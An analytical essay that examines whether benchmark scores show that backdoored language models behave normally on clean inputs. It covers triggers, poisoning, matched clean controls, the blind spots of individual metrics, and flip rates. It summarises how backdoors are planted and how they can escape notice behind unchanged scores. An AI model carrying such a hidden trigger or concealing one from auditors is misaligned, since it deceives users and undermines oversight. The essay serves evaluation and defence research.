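# Utility benchmarks as a test of clean performance in backdoored language models

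## What does clean performance mean for a model that writes text?

A backdoor in a language model is planted behaviour that should appear only under a condition the attacker has chosen. This condition, called the trigger, can be a word, a phrase, a date or a topic. The resulting behaviour, called the payload, can be a harmful answer, a refusal or a slanted opinion. A prompt without the trigger is a clean input, and on clean inputs the model should behave like any other model of its kind. Researchers who build backdoored models to study them usually check both that the trigger produces the payload and that the model behaves normally on clean inputs. They took their method for the second check from earlier work on image classifiers, where a single accuracy figure covered most of what needed checking, but such a figure covers much less for a model that writes open-ended text.

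A common way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the payload, so that the model learns the pairing along with everything else. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, builds a harmless version by fine-tuning small open models (training them further on a narrower set of examples) to name capital cities. The user often includes a wrong guess, for example by asking for Peru's capital and adding that it is probably Quito, and the model learns to answer Lima anyway. But a fraction of the training questions open with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the example replies to those questions agree with the user. The finished model answers Lima when asked in the ordinary way, but answers Quito when the user types the phrase and guesses Quito.

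Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears, which here means that the model agrees with the wrong guess. Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model gets right. Khilar measured each on 96 prompts. With a working backdoor, attack success was near 1.00, while clean accuracy stayed at about 0.88, its level without the poison.

An attacker needs a backdoor that works reliably and a model that still performs well on clean inputs. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) explains why for image classifiers. It describes a user who pays an outside firm to train a model, keeps back some labelled images, and accepts the model only if its accuracy on those images reaches a target. A backdoor that damages ordinary accuracy fails this check, so the model is never deployed. *BadNets* contrasts its attack with an earlier one on collaborative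 training, in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data could make a classifier mislabel a chosen class 99% of the time. Those errors would show up in any validation set. The *BadNets* street-sign classifier mistook a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed limit sign, but lost less than 1% of its accuracy on unmarked images. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) applies the same two requirements to language models, calling them "effectiveness" and "non-destructiveness".

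### Labels and paragraphs

Clean accuracy worked well for classifiers because a classifier's answer is one label from a fixed list, with no tone or length that could also vary. Two classifiers that both label an image correctly have given the same answer. Suppose a backdoored classifier labels a share *a* of the clean test images correctly and an honestly trained one a share *b*. They can disagree only on images that at least one of them gets wrong, which make up at most (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*) of the test set. If both are 99% accurate, that is at most 2%. High accuracy therefore limits how much ordinary behaviour can have changed, whatever the attacker did in training.

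The pattern that Gu and colleagues described still holds in recent classifier work. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests several kinds of classifier on two standard image sets. Poisoning changed clean accuracy by at most 0.0115 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The largest loss on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, was 0.033. Attack success ranged from 0.967 to 1.000 across both sets.

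Even for image classifiers, accuracy is only a nearly complete description of clean performance. The lower the accuracy, the more two equally accurate classifiers can disagree (at 88%, they could disagree on as much as 24% of the inputs). A test set may also contain few or none of the rare inputs on which a model goes wrong. These are gaps in coverage, though. For any image in the test set, comparing the model's label with the right answer is enough to tell whether the model was correct.

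A request to explain wind power has no fixed list of answers. Two replies can both be correct while one is curt and the other long, or one hedges every sentence, or one leaves the reader with a poor opinion of the people who build turbines. Any score reduces each reply to a number, and replies can differ in every way that number doesn't measure. The ceiling from the classifier case still applies to the scored property, but it doesn't limit these other differences.

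Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) give an example of this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They gave fine-tuned models a set of unsafe requests and used an automatic grader to mark whether each reply fulfilled the request. One request asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law over Easter dinner. One model replied with a vague remark about the economy and another with a string of abuse, and the grader marked both as fulfilling the request. A separate tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic scored the first reply 0.04 and the second 0.90.

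A backdoor's payload can even be a change in tone. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods, includes backdoors whose trigger makes an on-topic answer strongly negative and changes nothing else about the task. A grader who checked only for correct content could pass the answer both with and without the trigger. The same grader could also miss a milder negative tone in answers to clean inputs, if the poisoning had caused one.

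Khilar's clean accuracy avoids this problem because each question in the capital-city task has one right answer, which makes it in effect a classification task. The term is also used in looser settings. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports "clean accuracy" for poisoned chat models alongside attack success and "near-trigger accuracy", which covers prompts that contain something close to the trigger. For a model that writes text, clean accuracy has to be accuracy at a particular task, which the researcher chooses. Zhao and colleagues list older measures used in place of accuracy for generated text, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlap with a reference text, and perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Researchers now mostly report general benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following or chat quality.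 All of these measure only some properties of the text.

### Changed compared with what?

No single score describes clean behaviour, so the natural alternative is to compare the backdoored model with a clean one, property by property. The most informative control is a matched clean model, which starts from the same base model and goes through the same training on the same data, minus the poisoned examples. Collateral drift here means any difference on clean inputs between a backdoored model and its matched clean model. Hughes and colleagues, who trained a matched control for every configuration in their collection, use the term more narrowly, for shifts in a model's internal activations on clean inputs. The broader sense also includes changes users can see, such as those in refusals, length, tone and opinion.

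It is easier to compare the backdoored model with its base model, which anyone can download if the weights are public. But that comparison mixes the effect of the backdoor with the effect of fine-tuning, which changes a model even when every example is harmless. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on two ordinary instruction sets with the safety-related questions removed, and repeated each run with five random seeds. In every case, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests than their base models.

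Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows how large the confusion can get. Kaplan's models have no trigger or backdoor, but the design separates the effect of fine-tuning itself from the effect of harmful training content. One copy of a model trains on 6,000 medical questions with correct answers, and another trains on the same questions with subtly harmful answers. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B refused 87% of a set of harmful requests, the copy trained on correct answers refused 79%, and the copy trained on harmful answers refused 62%. The harmful copy's refusal rate is 25 points below the unmodified model's, but when the two trained copies are compared, 16 of those points are due to the harmful content.

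The test had only 35 questions, so the gap between 87% and 79% is within its noise. Other runs gave clearer results. On Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone cut refusals by 19 points, and on Qwen with reasoning switched off it cut them by 31. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons in advance and calls them exploratory, but they agree with Fraser and colleagues' findings. A researcher who poisoned either model and compared it only with the base model could easily blame the poison for a loss that any fine-tuning might have caused.

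Comparing a backdoored model with its base can also hide an effect of the poisoning. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the model's harmfulness score fell, probably because OpenAI adds its own safety measures. If ordinary fine-tuning lowers a score and poisoning raises it again, the backdoored model can have the same score as its base and still differ from its matched clean model.

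The overlap is just as strong inside the model. For each fine-tune, Khilar ranked every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary by how strongly the changes to the weights acted on it. The rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model correlated at 0.78. Most of what this measure picks up is common to fine-tuning in general and unrelated to a backdoor.

The control needs the same data as well as the same procedure. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on its own answers to the usual questions, harmfulness rose far less than it did with human-written answers, so the content or format of the examples appears to cause most of the increase. A clean fine-tune on a different dataset is therefore a poor substitute for one on matched data.

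Researchers also interpret "minus the poisoned examples" differently. Hughes and colleagues leave the poisoned examples out, so their controls train on slightly less data. Kaplan replaces each harmful answer with a correct one and keeps the amount of training fixed. The difference is probably minor at the 10% poisoning rate that Hughes and colleagues mostly use, but Kaplan's method seems clearly better at the 20% to 50% common in some laboratory backdoors, because leaving out that many examples would also shorten the training considerably.

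Comparing only one pair of models can mislead, even if the pair is well built. In the most extreme case that Fraser and colleagues saw, the same Llama model with the same data scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the random seed. A gap of 0.09 between one backdoored model and one control would therefore be weak evidence of collateral drift. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also cautions that controls sharing the backdoor's prompts can only test whether a detection method has found the backdoor or just the training data. These controls don't show how the method would perform on a benign model trained on the same content for a legitimate reason, such as one fine-tuned to talk about whales.

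Researchers can compare a backdoored model with a matched clean one, but a company that downloads a model from a public repository has no clean version to compare it with. Hughes and colleagues assume the same when they describe what a defender can use. Researchers can therefore measure some differences that a user could not notice.

### Three things "stealthy" can mean

Papers on backdoors often call an attack stealthy after reporting that it preserved clean performance. "Stealthy" can mean at least three things, and each requires very different evidence.

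The weakest meaning of clean performance is that the model scores well enough for someone to adopt it. This is the check that Gu and colleagues had in mind, and an ordinary benchmark tests it directly, provided that adopters decide by that benchmark. A backdoored model could lose several points and still reach the target accuracy, which might come from a service agreement or from a simpler model that the user trained in-house.

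A stronger claim is that the model's behaviour on clean inputs has not meaningfully changed. Hughes, Xing and colleagues come close to making this distinction in a blog post on their benchmark. They argue that a backdoor is worth defending against only if the model would pass a regular audit, which requires it to preserve capabilities and also "preserve reasonable model behavior". They rightly list these as separate conditions, since a model can keep all its knowledge of chemistry and start refusing harmless chemistry questions. "Reasonable" is still a weaker requirement than "unchanged", because an auditor might find a model reasonable even if it had become a little colder towards one politician.

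Preserving a model's behaviour on clean inputs may make a backdoor less effective, at least with the methods and model sizes that Hughes and colleagues tested. In one set of experiments, they penalised the model during training for departing from the base model's behaviour on clean inputs. Backdoors that switch off refusals then mostly failed, with an average attack success of about 9%, compared with 39% in comparable runs without the penalty. Backdoors that make the tone of answers more negative succeeded about 68% of the time, but that figure excludes runs on the largest model, which lost roughly half its general ability.

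The strongest claim is that no feasible test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this claim for classifiers, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the black-box version, someone who can only query the original and backdoored models cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. In the white-box version, which the paper proves for certain simple networks, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one, even with access to the full weights and training data.

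Later, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended these proofs towards language models by assuming indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong method of scrambling programs. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes constructions of that sort as "far from practical". A more basic mismatch, as Khilar points out, is that the proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights. An attacker who has to install the backdoor through poisoned examples may be much worse off. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that if a model can learn to recognise a trigger from examples, then an auditor who holds the weights can reconstruct what it learned. The impossibility results therefore lend little support to a paper that poisons a chat model's fine-tuning data, finds its benchmark scores intact and calls the backdoor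 undetectable.

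## Which benchmarks have replaced clean accuracy, and what does each one score?

Whether an intact benchmark score supports even a modest claim of stealth depends on how the benchmark scores the model's behaviour. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) trace much of the difficulty to what they call the Key Problem. Two answers can mean the same thing in different words, and the best automatic tools for recognising this are language models, which are also what the benchmark is testing. A benchmark can work around the problem by counting the words an answer shares with a reference, limiting the model to fixed options, setting tasks that a short program can check, or asking a second model for a grade. Each method leaves out different properties of the answer.

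| Measure | What the model receives | What counts towards the score | What cannot affect the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap (ROUGE, BLEU) | A text to summarise or translate | Words and phrases in common with a human-written reference | Truth, tone and coherence, except through the choice of matching words |
| Perplexity on held-out text | Existing text | The probability the model gives to each next token | Anything about the text the model would write itself |
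| Multiple choice by likelihood (MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag) | A question and a fixed set of answers | Whether the right answer gets the highest probability | Tone, length, hedging and refusals |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | A request with checkable conditions | Whether a program finds the conditions met | Truth, tone and opinion in a reply that meets them |
| Judged chat quality (MT-Bench) | Open-ended questions | A grade from another language model | Behaviour on other prompts, and qualities the judge disregards |
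| Untriggered payload rate | Prompts of the kind the backdoor targets, minus the trigger | The share of replies that contain the payload | Every change other than the payload |

### Overlap with a reference text

In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) studied backdoors that slant a model's summaries, translations or text continuations whenever the input contains a trigger word. A backdoored news summariser, for example, writes a positive summary of any article that mentions a certain name. They point out that the attack is possible only because an article has many acceptable summaries, so a summary can be slanted and still be correct. They also could not use clean accuracy, because there is no single correct output to check against.

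Instead of clean accuracy, researchers used the standard scores for each task. For summaries this was ROUGE, which compares the model's summary with a reference summary written by a person. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the single words they share. If the model's summary has *m* words, the reference has *r*, and they share *k*, the score is 2*k*/(*m* + *r*). BLEU, the usual score for translation, similarly counts shared sequences of one to four words.

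One test article was about a lion that had escaped from a South African wildlife park. When the article contained the trigger, a model trained to be insulting wrote: "A lazy lion has escaped from a national park in South Africa." Nine of its 12 words also appear in the 20-word reference summary, so the score is 18/32, or about 56 out of 100. The original model's neutral summary was longer and scored 47.6. The word "lazy" lowered the score no more than any other adjective missing from the reference would have.

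ROUGE can also barely change on clean inputs when the summaries themselves change a lot. To keep the slant out of summaries of articles without the trigger, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added terms to the training that pushed those summaries in the opposite direction. In one run with these terms at reduced strength, 40.8% of the summaries of clean articles were positive and ROUGE-1 was 41.8. In another with the terms at full strength, only about half as many were positive (20.7%), but ROUGE-1 was just 0.8 points lower, at 41.0.

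The gap was wider still on a set of patents. The original model scored 40.1 and wrote positive summaries 83.6% of the time, while the backdoored model scored 39.4 on clean patents and wrote positive summaries 44.3% of the time. The comparison is slightly uneven because the original model's inputs had the trigger word inserted, but one odd word in a patent seems unlikely to account for a 39-point difference in positive summaries.

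These shifts are visible because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also ran a sentiment classifier on the clean outputs. They state that neither ROUGE nor BLEU, which score overlap, measures truthfulness or coherence. A later paper that copied only the ROUGE scores would have left out the sentiment results, which are more informative.

For models that simply continue a text, they reported perplexity. The evaluator feeds the model existing text, here news articles, and records the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

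perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(token *i* | earlier tokens))

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/26 would have a perplexity of 26. Because the model generates no text during this test, a backdoored model could match the original's perplexity and still write differently. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's backdoored GPT-2 had a perplexity of 26.6 on clean text, against 26.3 for the original. A classifier rated 34.8% of its outputs positive, against 48.3% of the original's (again with the trigger word inserted in the original's inputs).

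### Picking the likeliest option

Overlap scores suit tasks with a human-written reference, such as summarising. When general-purpose chat models became dominant, evaluators needed a test of broad ability, and most often returned to questions with fixed answers. MMLU contains four-option questions in 57 subjects. ARC uses the same format for school science, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible ending to a short description of an everyday scene. Biderman and colleagues describe multiple choice as the most common approach in the literature.

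Multiple choice looks like a return to clean accuracy, since every question again has one right answer. But the usual scoring procedure doesn't ask the model to answer. The evaluator gives the model the question, appends one of the options, and reads off the probability the model assigns to that option's tokens:

score(option) = Σ log *P*(token *i* of the option | question, earlier tokens of the option)

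The evaluator repeats this for every option and takes the one with the highest score as the model's choice. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary generation, in which the model computes a new token at every step until the reply is finished. Likelihood scoring needs only one pass through the model per option. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), which tests everyday knowledge in six languages, still uses this method and cites avoiding free-form answers as an advantage. It describes the method as "standard lm-eval protocol", referring to the evaluation library that Biderman and colleagues maintain.

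Comparing only the probabilities of the answer letters makes knowledge easier to measure, because an evaluator doesn't have to decide whether "Lima, of course" matches "Lima". But the score then depends only on which option ranks first, so it can miss changes in clean behaviour. Suppose a model, asked about a virus, has a 97% probability of opening with a refusal, 2% of opening with the letter C, and 1% of opening with any of the other three letters. A user would nearly always get a refusal, but the evaluator compares only the four letters, records C, and marks the question correct if C is right.

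*My Answer is C* (2024) compared the likeliest first token with the answer that chat models wrote, and found that the first token was a poor guide to the written answer, especially on sensitive topics where refusals were likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) scored four chat models on MMLU in both ways. Gemma-7B got 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer, and Llama-2-7B got 34.9% and 43.1%, while Mistral-7B's two scores were almost equal. The size of the gap may well be different in newer models, but the two procedures measure different things in any model.

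Some evaluators therefore let the model write an answer and then extract the letter it chose. This is an improvement because it counts a refusal as wrong. It still ignores the rest of the text, so a model could add an insult or a political aside to every correct answer without lowering its score.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *BI-GRPO*, use reinforcement learning to plant a trigger that makes a chat model comply with harmful requests. They ran MMLU before and after the attack to check for lost ability. Qwen2.5-7B went from 74.1% to 73.6%, and Llama-2-7B from 47.2% to 47.1% without the trigger. They conclude that the attack has a negligible effect on general capabilities, "further validating the stealthiness of the backdoor".

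The first half of this conclusion is reasonable, but the second doesn't follow from MMLU. Ji and colleagues define stealthiness as the model keeping its original safety behaviour on clean inputs, which MMLU doesn't measure. Their more relevant evidence comes from sending each model five sets of harmful prompts without the trigger and comparing the share of unsafe replies before and after the attack. On four of the sets, the Llama model stayed within about three percentage points of its original rate. On the fifth, a set of prompts about misuse and addiction, unsafe replies rose from 1.1% to 12.1%, while the model's MMLU score changed by a tenth of a point.

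Qwen2.5-7B changed in the other direction. Its unsafe replies on StrongREJECT fell from 22.6% to 0.6% when the trigger was absent. Ji and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it may be one for the user, but it is still a large change in clean behaviour that somebody comparing the model with the original could notice. Their training also rewarded short replies to prompts without the trigger, and a multiple-choice test cannot show whether the model's replies to harmless questions became shorter too.

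Ji and colleagues ran older attacks for comparison, and one gave a more extreme result. It used a publicly released model whose makers had poisoned the human-preference data behind its safety training. Without the trigger, the model gave a non-empty reply to only 9.1% of the prompts in one set and 11.1% in another. Anyone chatting with it would have noticed this within minutes, but a test scored by likelihood does not require a reply, so it could miss the fault completely unless the model's knowledge had also suffered.

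### Program checks and model judges

Instruction-following tests require the model to write. IFEval, the best known, uses requests with conditions that a short program can verify, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or a ban on commas. The score is the share of conditions that the replies meet. Biderman and colleagues note that such automatic checkers are rarely available, and IFEval is reliable because it includes only requests that can be checked this way. A poisoned model would lose points if it stopped following formatting requests or began to refuse them, but not if it wrote false or hostile text that met the conditions.

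Chat benchmarks graded by a model come closest to having a person read the answers. MT-Bench consists of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, and a strong language model grades every reply out of ten. Any property of the reply could affect the grade, but in practice the grade mostly reflects how helpful the reply is. Biderman and colleagues warn that model graders have known flaws. The 80 general questions also cover few topics, so if poisoning changes how a model writes about one company or politician, MT-Bench may not include any prompt that would reveal the change.

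*CLEANGEN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench to measure the side effects of a defence, CleanGen, that runs while the suspect model is writing. A second model, which the same attacker has not compromised, computes a probability for each token. If the suspect model's probability is at least 20 times as high, CleanGen discards the token and uses the second model's choice. In tests against five backdoors, attack success fell to 3% or less.

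CleanGen seems to have reduced ordinary helpfulness very little. The largest drop in the MT-Bench score was 0.04 points, and the score rose slightly for two of the five models. Pruning, a rival defence that deletes some of the model's weights, lowered scores by between 1.9 and 3.9 points, with one model falling from 5.81 to 2.30. These larger drops show that MT-Bench can detect severe damage, which makes the near-zero change under CleanGen more informative.

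Li, Xu and colleagues compared each backdoored model only with itself, with and without the defence. This is the right comparison for measuring how much a defence reduces performance, but it cannot show what the backdoor had already done to the model's clean behaviour, because it includes no clean model.

They also used only the grades for the first question of each pair, since most of their models could follow instructions but not hold a conversation. One of the five backdoors was built for multi-turn conversations, so the score could not reflect any change in how that model handled an ordinary follow-up. Another, virtual prompt injection, slants answers about a chosen topic, which a general question set will rarely touch.

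Alongside the grades, the CleanGen paper reports the share of tokens that CleanGen replaced, which was always under 5% on clean prompts. This figure is in some ways better evidence than the grades because it measures how much the text changed. An average grade can stay the same when half the answers improve and half get worse.

### Counting the payload on clean inputs

Another approach is to look for the payload directly. *BACKDOORLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers eight kinds of attack on six model architectures, and for most of them reports attack success with and without the trigger. One backdoor makes Llama-2-7B refuse whatever the user asks. The backdoored model gave the planted refusal on 94.5% of triggered prompts and 2.5% of clean ones, compared with 0.3% for the original model. The paper also reports both rates for slanted sentiment and harmful compliance, and the rates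 of harmful compliance without the trigger are often far from zero.

The untriggered payload rate is much more relevant to a stealth claim than MMLU is, because it measures the behaviour a suspicious user would look for, but it measures only that behaviour. A model with a planted refusal could become terser or more hesitant on clean prompts, and the rate would not include these changes unless the classifier labelled them as the payload. If the payload is a negative tone about one subject, the rate does not measure refusals.

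Li, Huang and colleagues use general measures more sparingly. They report clean accuracy on mathematics and similar tasks for attacks on step-by-step reasoning, and perplexity for defences. When the payload was a refusal, average perplexity stayed at about 7.7 under most defences but rose to 11.9 under pruning. Perplexity and MT-Bench thus both indicate that pruning seriously harms a language model.

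In *ELBA-Bench*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) criticized existing benchmarks for backdoor attacks for a "singular focus" on attack success that overlooked stealthiness and performance on clean samples. The only earlier benchmark they compare with theirs is BackdoorLLM. The criticism overstates that benchmark's narrowness, since BackdoorLLM also reports rates measured without the trigger. But it is partly right, because those rates don't show whether a poisoned model has kept its general abilities, and BackdoorLLM's main tests of data poisoning include no measure that does.

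ELBA-Bench mostly returns to task accuracy. Across more than 1,300 experiments, it reports clean accuracy on labelled datasets and, for code, the share of clean requests the model handles successfully. With Llama-2-7B, that share ranged from 41% to 71% depending on the attack. The differences suggest that some attacks do much more damage than others, but the comparison includes no unpoisoned model, so the size of the damage is unclear. ELBA-Bench also measures changes in perplexity and in meaning, which it classifies as measures of stealthiness. These seem to describe how conspicuous the trigger is in a prompt rather than how the model behaves when the trigger is absent.

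Its most useful addition is probably the false trigger rate, the share of inputs with a wrong or incomplete trigger that still produce the payload. In tests of two attacks on Mistral-7B using a set of tweets, the first model had slightly higher clean accuracy than the second (93.0% against 91.5%), but its false trigger rate was 100%, against 5% for the second. Clean accuracy did not reflect this difference because ordinary tweets rarely contain anything close to the trigger.

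### Why researchers still report general benchmarks

General benchmarks have several advantages, especially when they are scored by likelihood, which takes little compute. A four-option question takes four passes through the model, while a written answer of several hundred tokens takes several hundred passes and then has to be graded by a person or a program. A researcher with dozens of poisoned models to check can run MMLU on all of them. Careful human grading of every model would cost far more, and Biderman and colleagues add that human graders have their own biases.

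An outside benchmark also makes it harder for researchers to tailor the test to their attack. If they write their own test of clean behaviour after building the attack, they can, even with good intentions, write one that the attack will pass. The questions in MMLU were fixed years earlier by people with no stake in the result. This protects only partially against bias, because researchers still choose which benchmarks to report, and Biderman and colleagues describe steady pressure to pick flattering ones.

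Scores on the same benchmark are less comparable across papers than they seem, because they depend on how the test is run. Biderman and colleagues tested the same models on ARC with two common prompt styles, one that scores the text of each answer and another that lists lettered options. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with the first and 72.4% with the second, while the older GPT-NeoX-20B did better with the first. Scores in backdoor papers vary in a similar way. For the unpoisoned Llama-2-7B chat model on MMLU, *Look at the Text* reports 34.9% or 43.1%, depending on the scoring method. Ji and colleagues report 47.2%, but they included five worked examples in the prompt, where *Look at the Text* used none. These scores for one model span about 12 points, while the losses that backdoor papers call negligible are usually under one point. A before-and-after comparison with identical settings avoids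 most of this problem, but it still affects comparisons of losses between papers.

The best reason for running these tests is that attacks sometimes severely damage a model's clean performance. ELBA-Bench includes an attack called BadChain, which poisons the worked examples in a prompt without changing the model's weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy on clean questions from 57% to under 5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the worst losses to prompts in which every example was poisoned. Anyone using the model for arithmetic would notice such a loss, and a single run of a standard benchmark is enough to detect it. General benchmarks are therefore a sensible first filter, because failing one is strong evidence that an attack is not stealthy, although passing is only weak evidence that it is.

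People who choose open-weight models often look at published benchmark results, so the scores are relevant to the weakest kind of stealth claim. There is little direct evidence of how they decide. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) state in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* that researchers and companies rely on benchmark scores to judge models, and they based a family of attacks, BenchDoor, on that premise. The attacker offers training data that both raises the developer's score and plants a backdoor. In the version that leaves the benchmark untouched, scores rose by 2 to 37 points, and the payload appeared on at least 91% of triggered inputs. Wu and colleagues did not test whether real developers would take the data, and they ran each configuration only once.

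On two of the three tasks, the gain is relative to the model before any fine-tuning, so a matched clean model might have gained as much or more.

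## How much change can hide behind an unchanged score?

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so it can stay the same while the answers behind it change. Gains on some questions can cancel losses on others, and a large change on one topic can barely affect an average over hundreds of questions on other topics. A test may also have too few questions to distinguish a real loss from chance, or its scoring rule may ignore the property that changed. The amount of change that each of these can hide is simple to calculate, and it is often larger than the losses that backdoor papers report.

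### Gains that cancel losses

The ceiling on disagreement between two classifiers also applies to language models on benchmarks. If a clean model and a backdoored one both answer a share *a* of the questions correctly, and *a* is at least 0.5, one can be right where the other is wrong on up to 2(1 − *a*) of the questions. At 86% accuracy, that is up to 28% of the questions.

Real models stay well below this limit. The best evidence on how far they differ comes from research on compression, which makes a model cheaper to run, usually by storing its weights less precisely. A developer who compresses a model, like an attacker who plants a backdoor, wants the altered version to pass for the original, and usually offers an almost unchanged benchmark score as proof. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* and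 counted "flips", questions on which a model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

In most of their tests, accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, but a much larger share of answers flipped. An 8-bit version of Yi-6B had exactly the same MMLU score as the original, 62.95%, although 3.6% of its answers had flipped. A 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B kept its score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, while 6.1% of its answers flipped. A Cohere model scored 69.5% on the GSM8K mathematics problems both before and after compression, but 12.4% of its answers flipped.

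Gains can offset most of the losses, even though a random disturbance ought to spoil more answers than it repairs when each question has one right option and several wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues found that the models' wrong answers changed more easily than their right ones because the gap in probability between the top two options was smaller. In a 4-bit version of Llama-2-70B, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. The reported totals imply that about half of those changed wrong answers became right. Losses came to about 3.2% of all questions and gains to 2.4%, so the score fell by only 0.8 points.

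Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, because it averages over tokens. When the same researchers added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama-2-13B, perplexity stayed at 5.70 at every noise level. But the share of tokens in a reference text that matched the model's top prediction fell from 61.3% to 21.5%.

Later work found the same pattern on a larger scale. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records. The median flip rate was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 145 of the comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. The most extreme case was an MMLU subject with 198 questions, where 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. Singh notes that exact ties are more likely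 to occur by chance on such a small test. Ordinary updates can change even more answers. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a study of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, found reliable changes on 21% of questions after a minor update and 28% after a move to a new generation.

A flip count needs a baseline, however. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same uncompressed Llama model twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its answers flipped. Changing the hardware or the serving software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Rounding errors vary with the order in which the computer does its calculations, and they can change an answer when two options are nearly tied. The paper also compares two compressed versions with nearly equal flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first had lost no accuracy, while the second had clearly lost some.

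Kübler and colleagues therefore argue that flips are a poor way to decide whether a model has become worse. This is convincing for compression, where a developer mostly cares about quality. But someone who claims that a backdoor leaves clean behaviour unchanged has to rule out changes in both directions, so a flip rate well above the baseline is relevant even if accuracy stays the same.

None of these compressed models had a backdoor, and compression is an imperfect analogy for poisoning. Compression disturbs a model more or less at random, while poisoning trains it towards a particular behaviour, so the side effects of poisoning may cancel out less in the overall score. Two clean fine-tunes with different random seeds will also disagree on some questions, so flips between a backdoored model and its matched clean model are evidence of collateral drift only if they outnumber the flips between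 two clean models.

It is also uncertain how much flips matter to users. Dutta and colleagues read Llama-2-70B's replies to MT-Bench questions and judged the compressed versions clearly worse, although their MMLU scores were within a point of the original's. Asked to start every sentence with an A, for example, the 4-bit version produced a series of sentences with the second word capitalised. They acknowledge that this reading was subjective and that a high flip rate is only a warning that behaviour has changed.

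### Changes on rare topics

Cancellation requires changes in both directions. A change in one direction can also leave an average almost untouched if it affects few of the prompts. If a topic makes up a share *w* of a test, and quality on that topic changes by *d* while everything else stays the same, then

change in the average = *w* × *d*

A backdoor that slants answers about one subject could easily leave the average score almost unchanged. Suppose the quality of those answers drops by 2 points on a ten-point scale, as it did for prompts about the target politician in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023). If the subject accounts for 0.5% of the test, the average falls by 0.01 points. Even if every answer on the subject went from 10 to the lowest grade of 1, the average would fall by only 0.045 points.

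An ordinary chat benchmark couldn't detect a shift of 0.01. Dutta and colleagues saw one compressed model's MT-Bench grade rise by 0.35 points, and they attribute such improvements to noise in the grading. The benchmark could also miss the topic entirely. If each of its 80 questions had a 0.5% chance of being about the topic, there would be a 0.995⁸⁰, or about 67%, chance that none were.

Combining several tests into one figure can also hide a change. Ji and colleagues used five sets of harmful prompts. On one set, unsafe replies rose by 11 points, which would have added only 2.2 points to an average over all five. The rise is visible only because they reported each set separately.

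Changes also tend to concentrate in particular parts of a test. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines compressed reward models, which score the answers of other models. In one of them, 3.0% of decisions flipped, while accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 0.34 points. Across the models in the study, flip rates were in the low single digits on easy chat comparisons but reached 12–13% on comparisons designed to be misleading. An overall flip rate would therefore also understate the change on the hardest cases.

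### Too few questions

A change that affects a whole test can still go unnoticed if the test is short. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, by altering only a small memory component. The trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. To check its ordinary abilities, they asked the original and backdoored models the same 100 factual questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, without the trigger. The original answered 87 correctly and the backdoored model 84. They describe this difference as "within normal sampling noise" and conclude that ordinary usefulness is largely intact.

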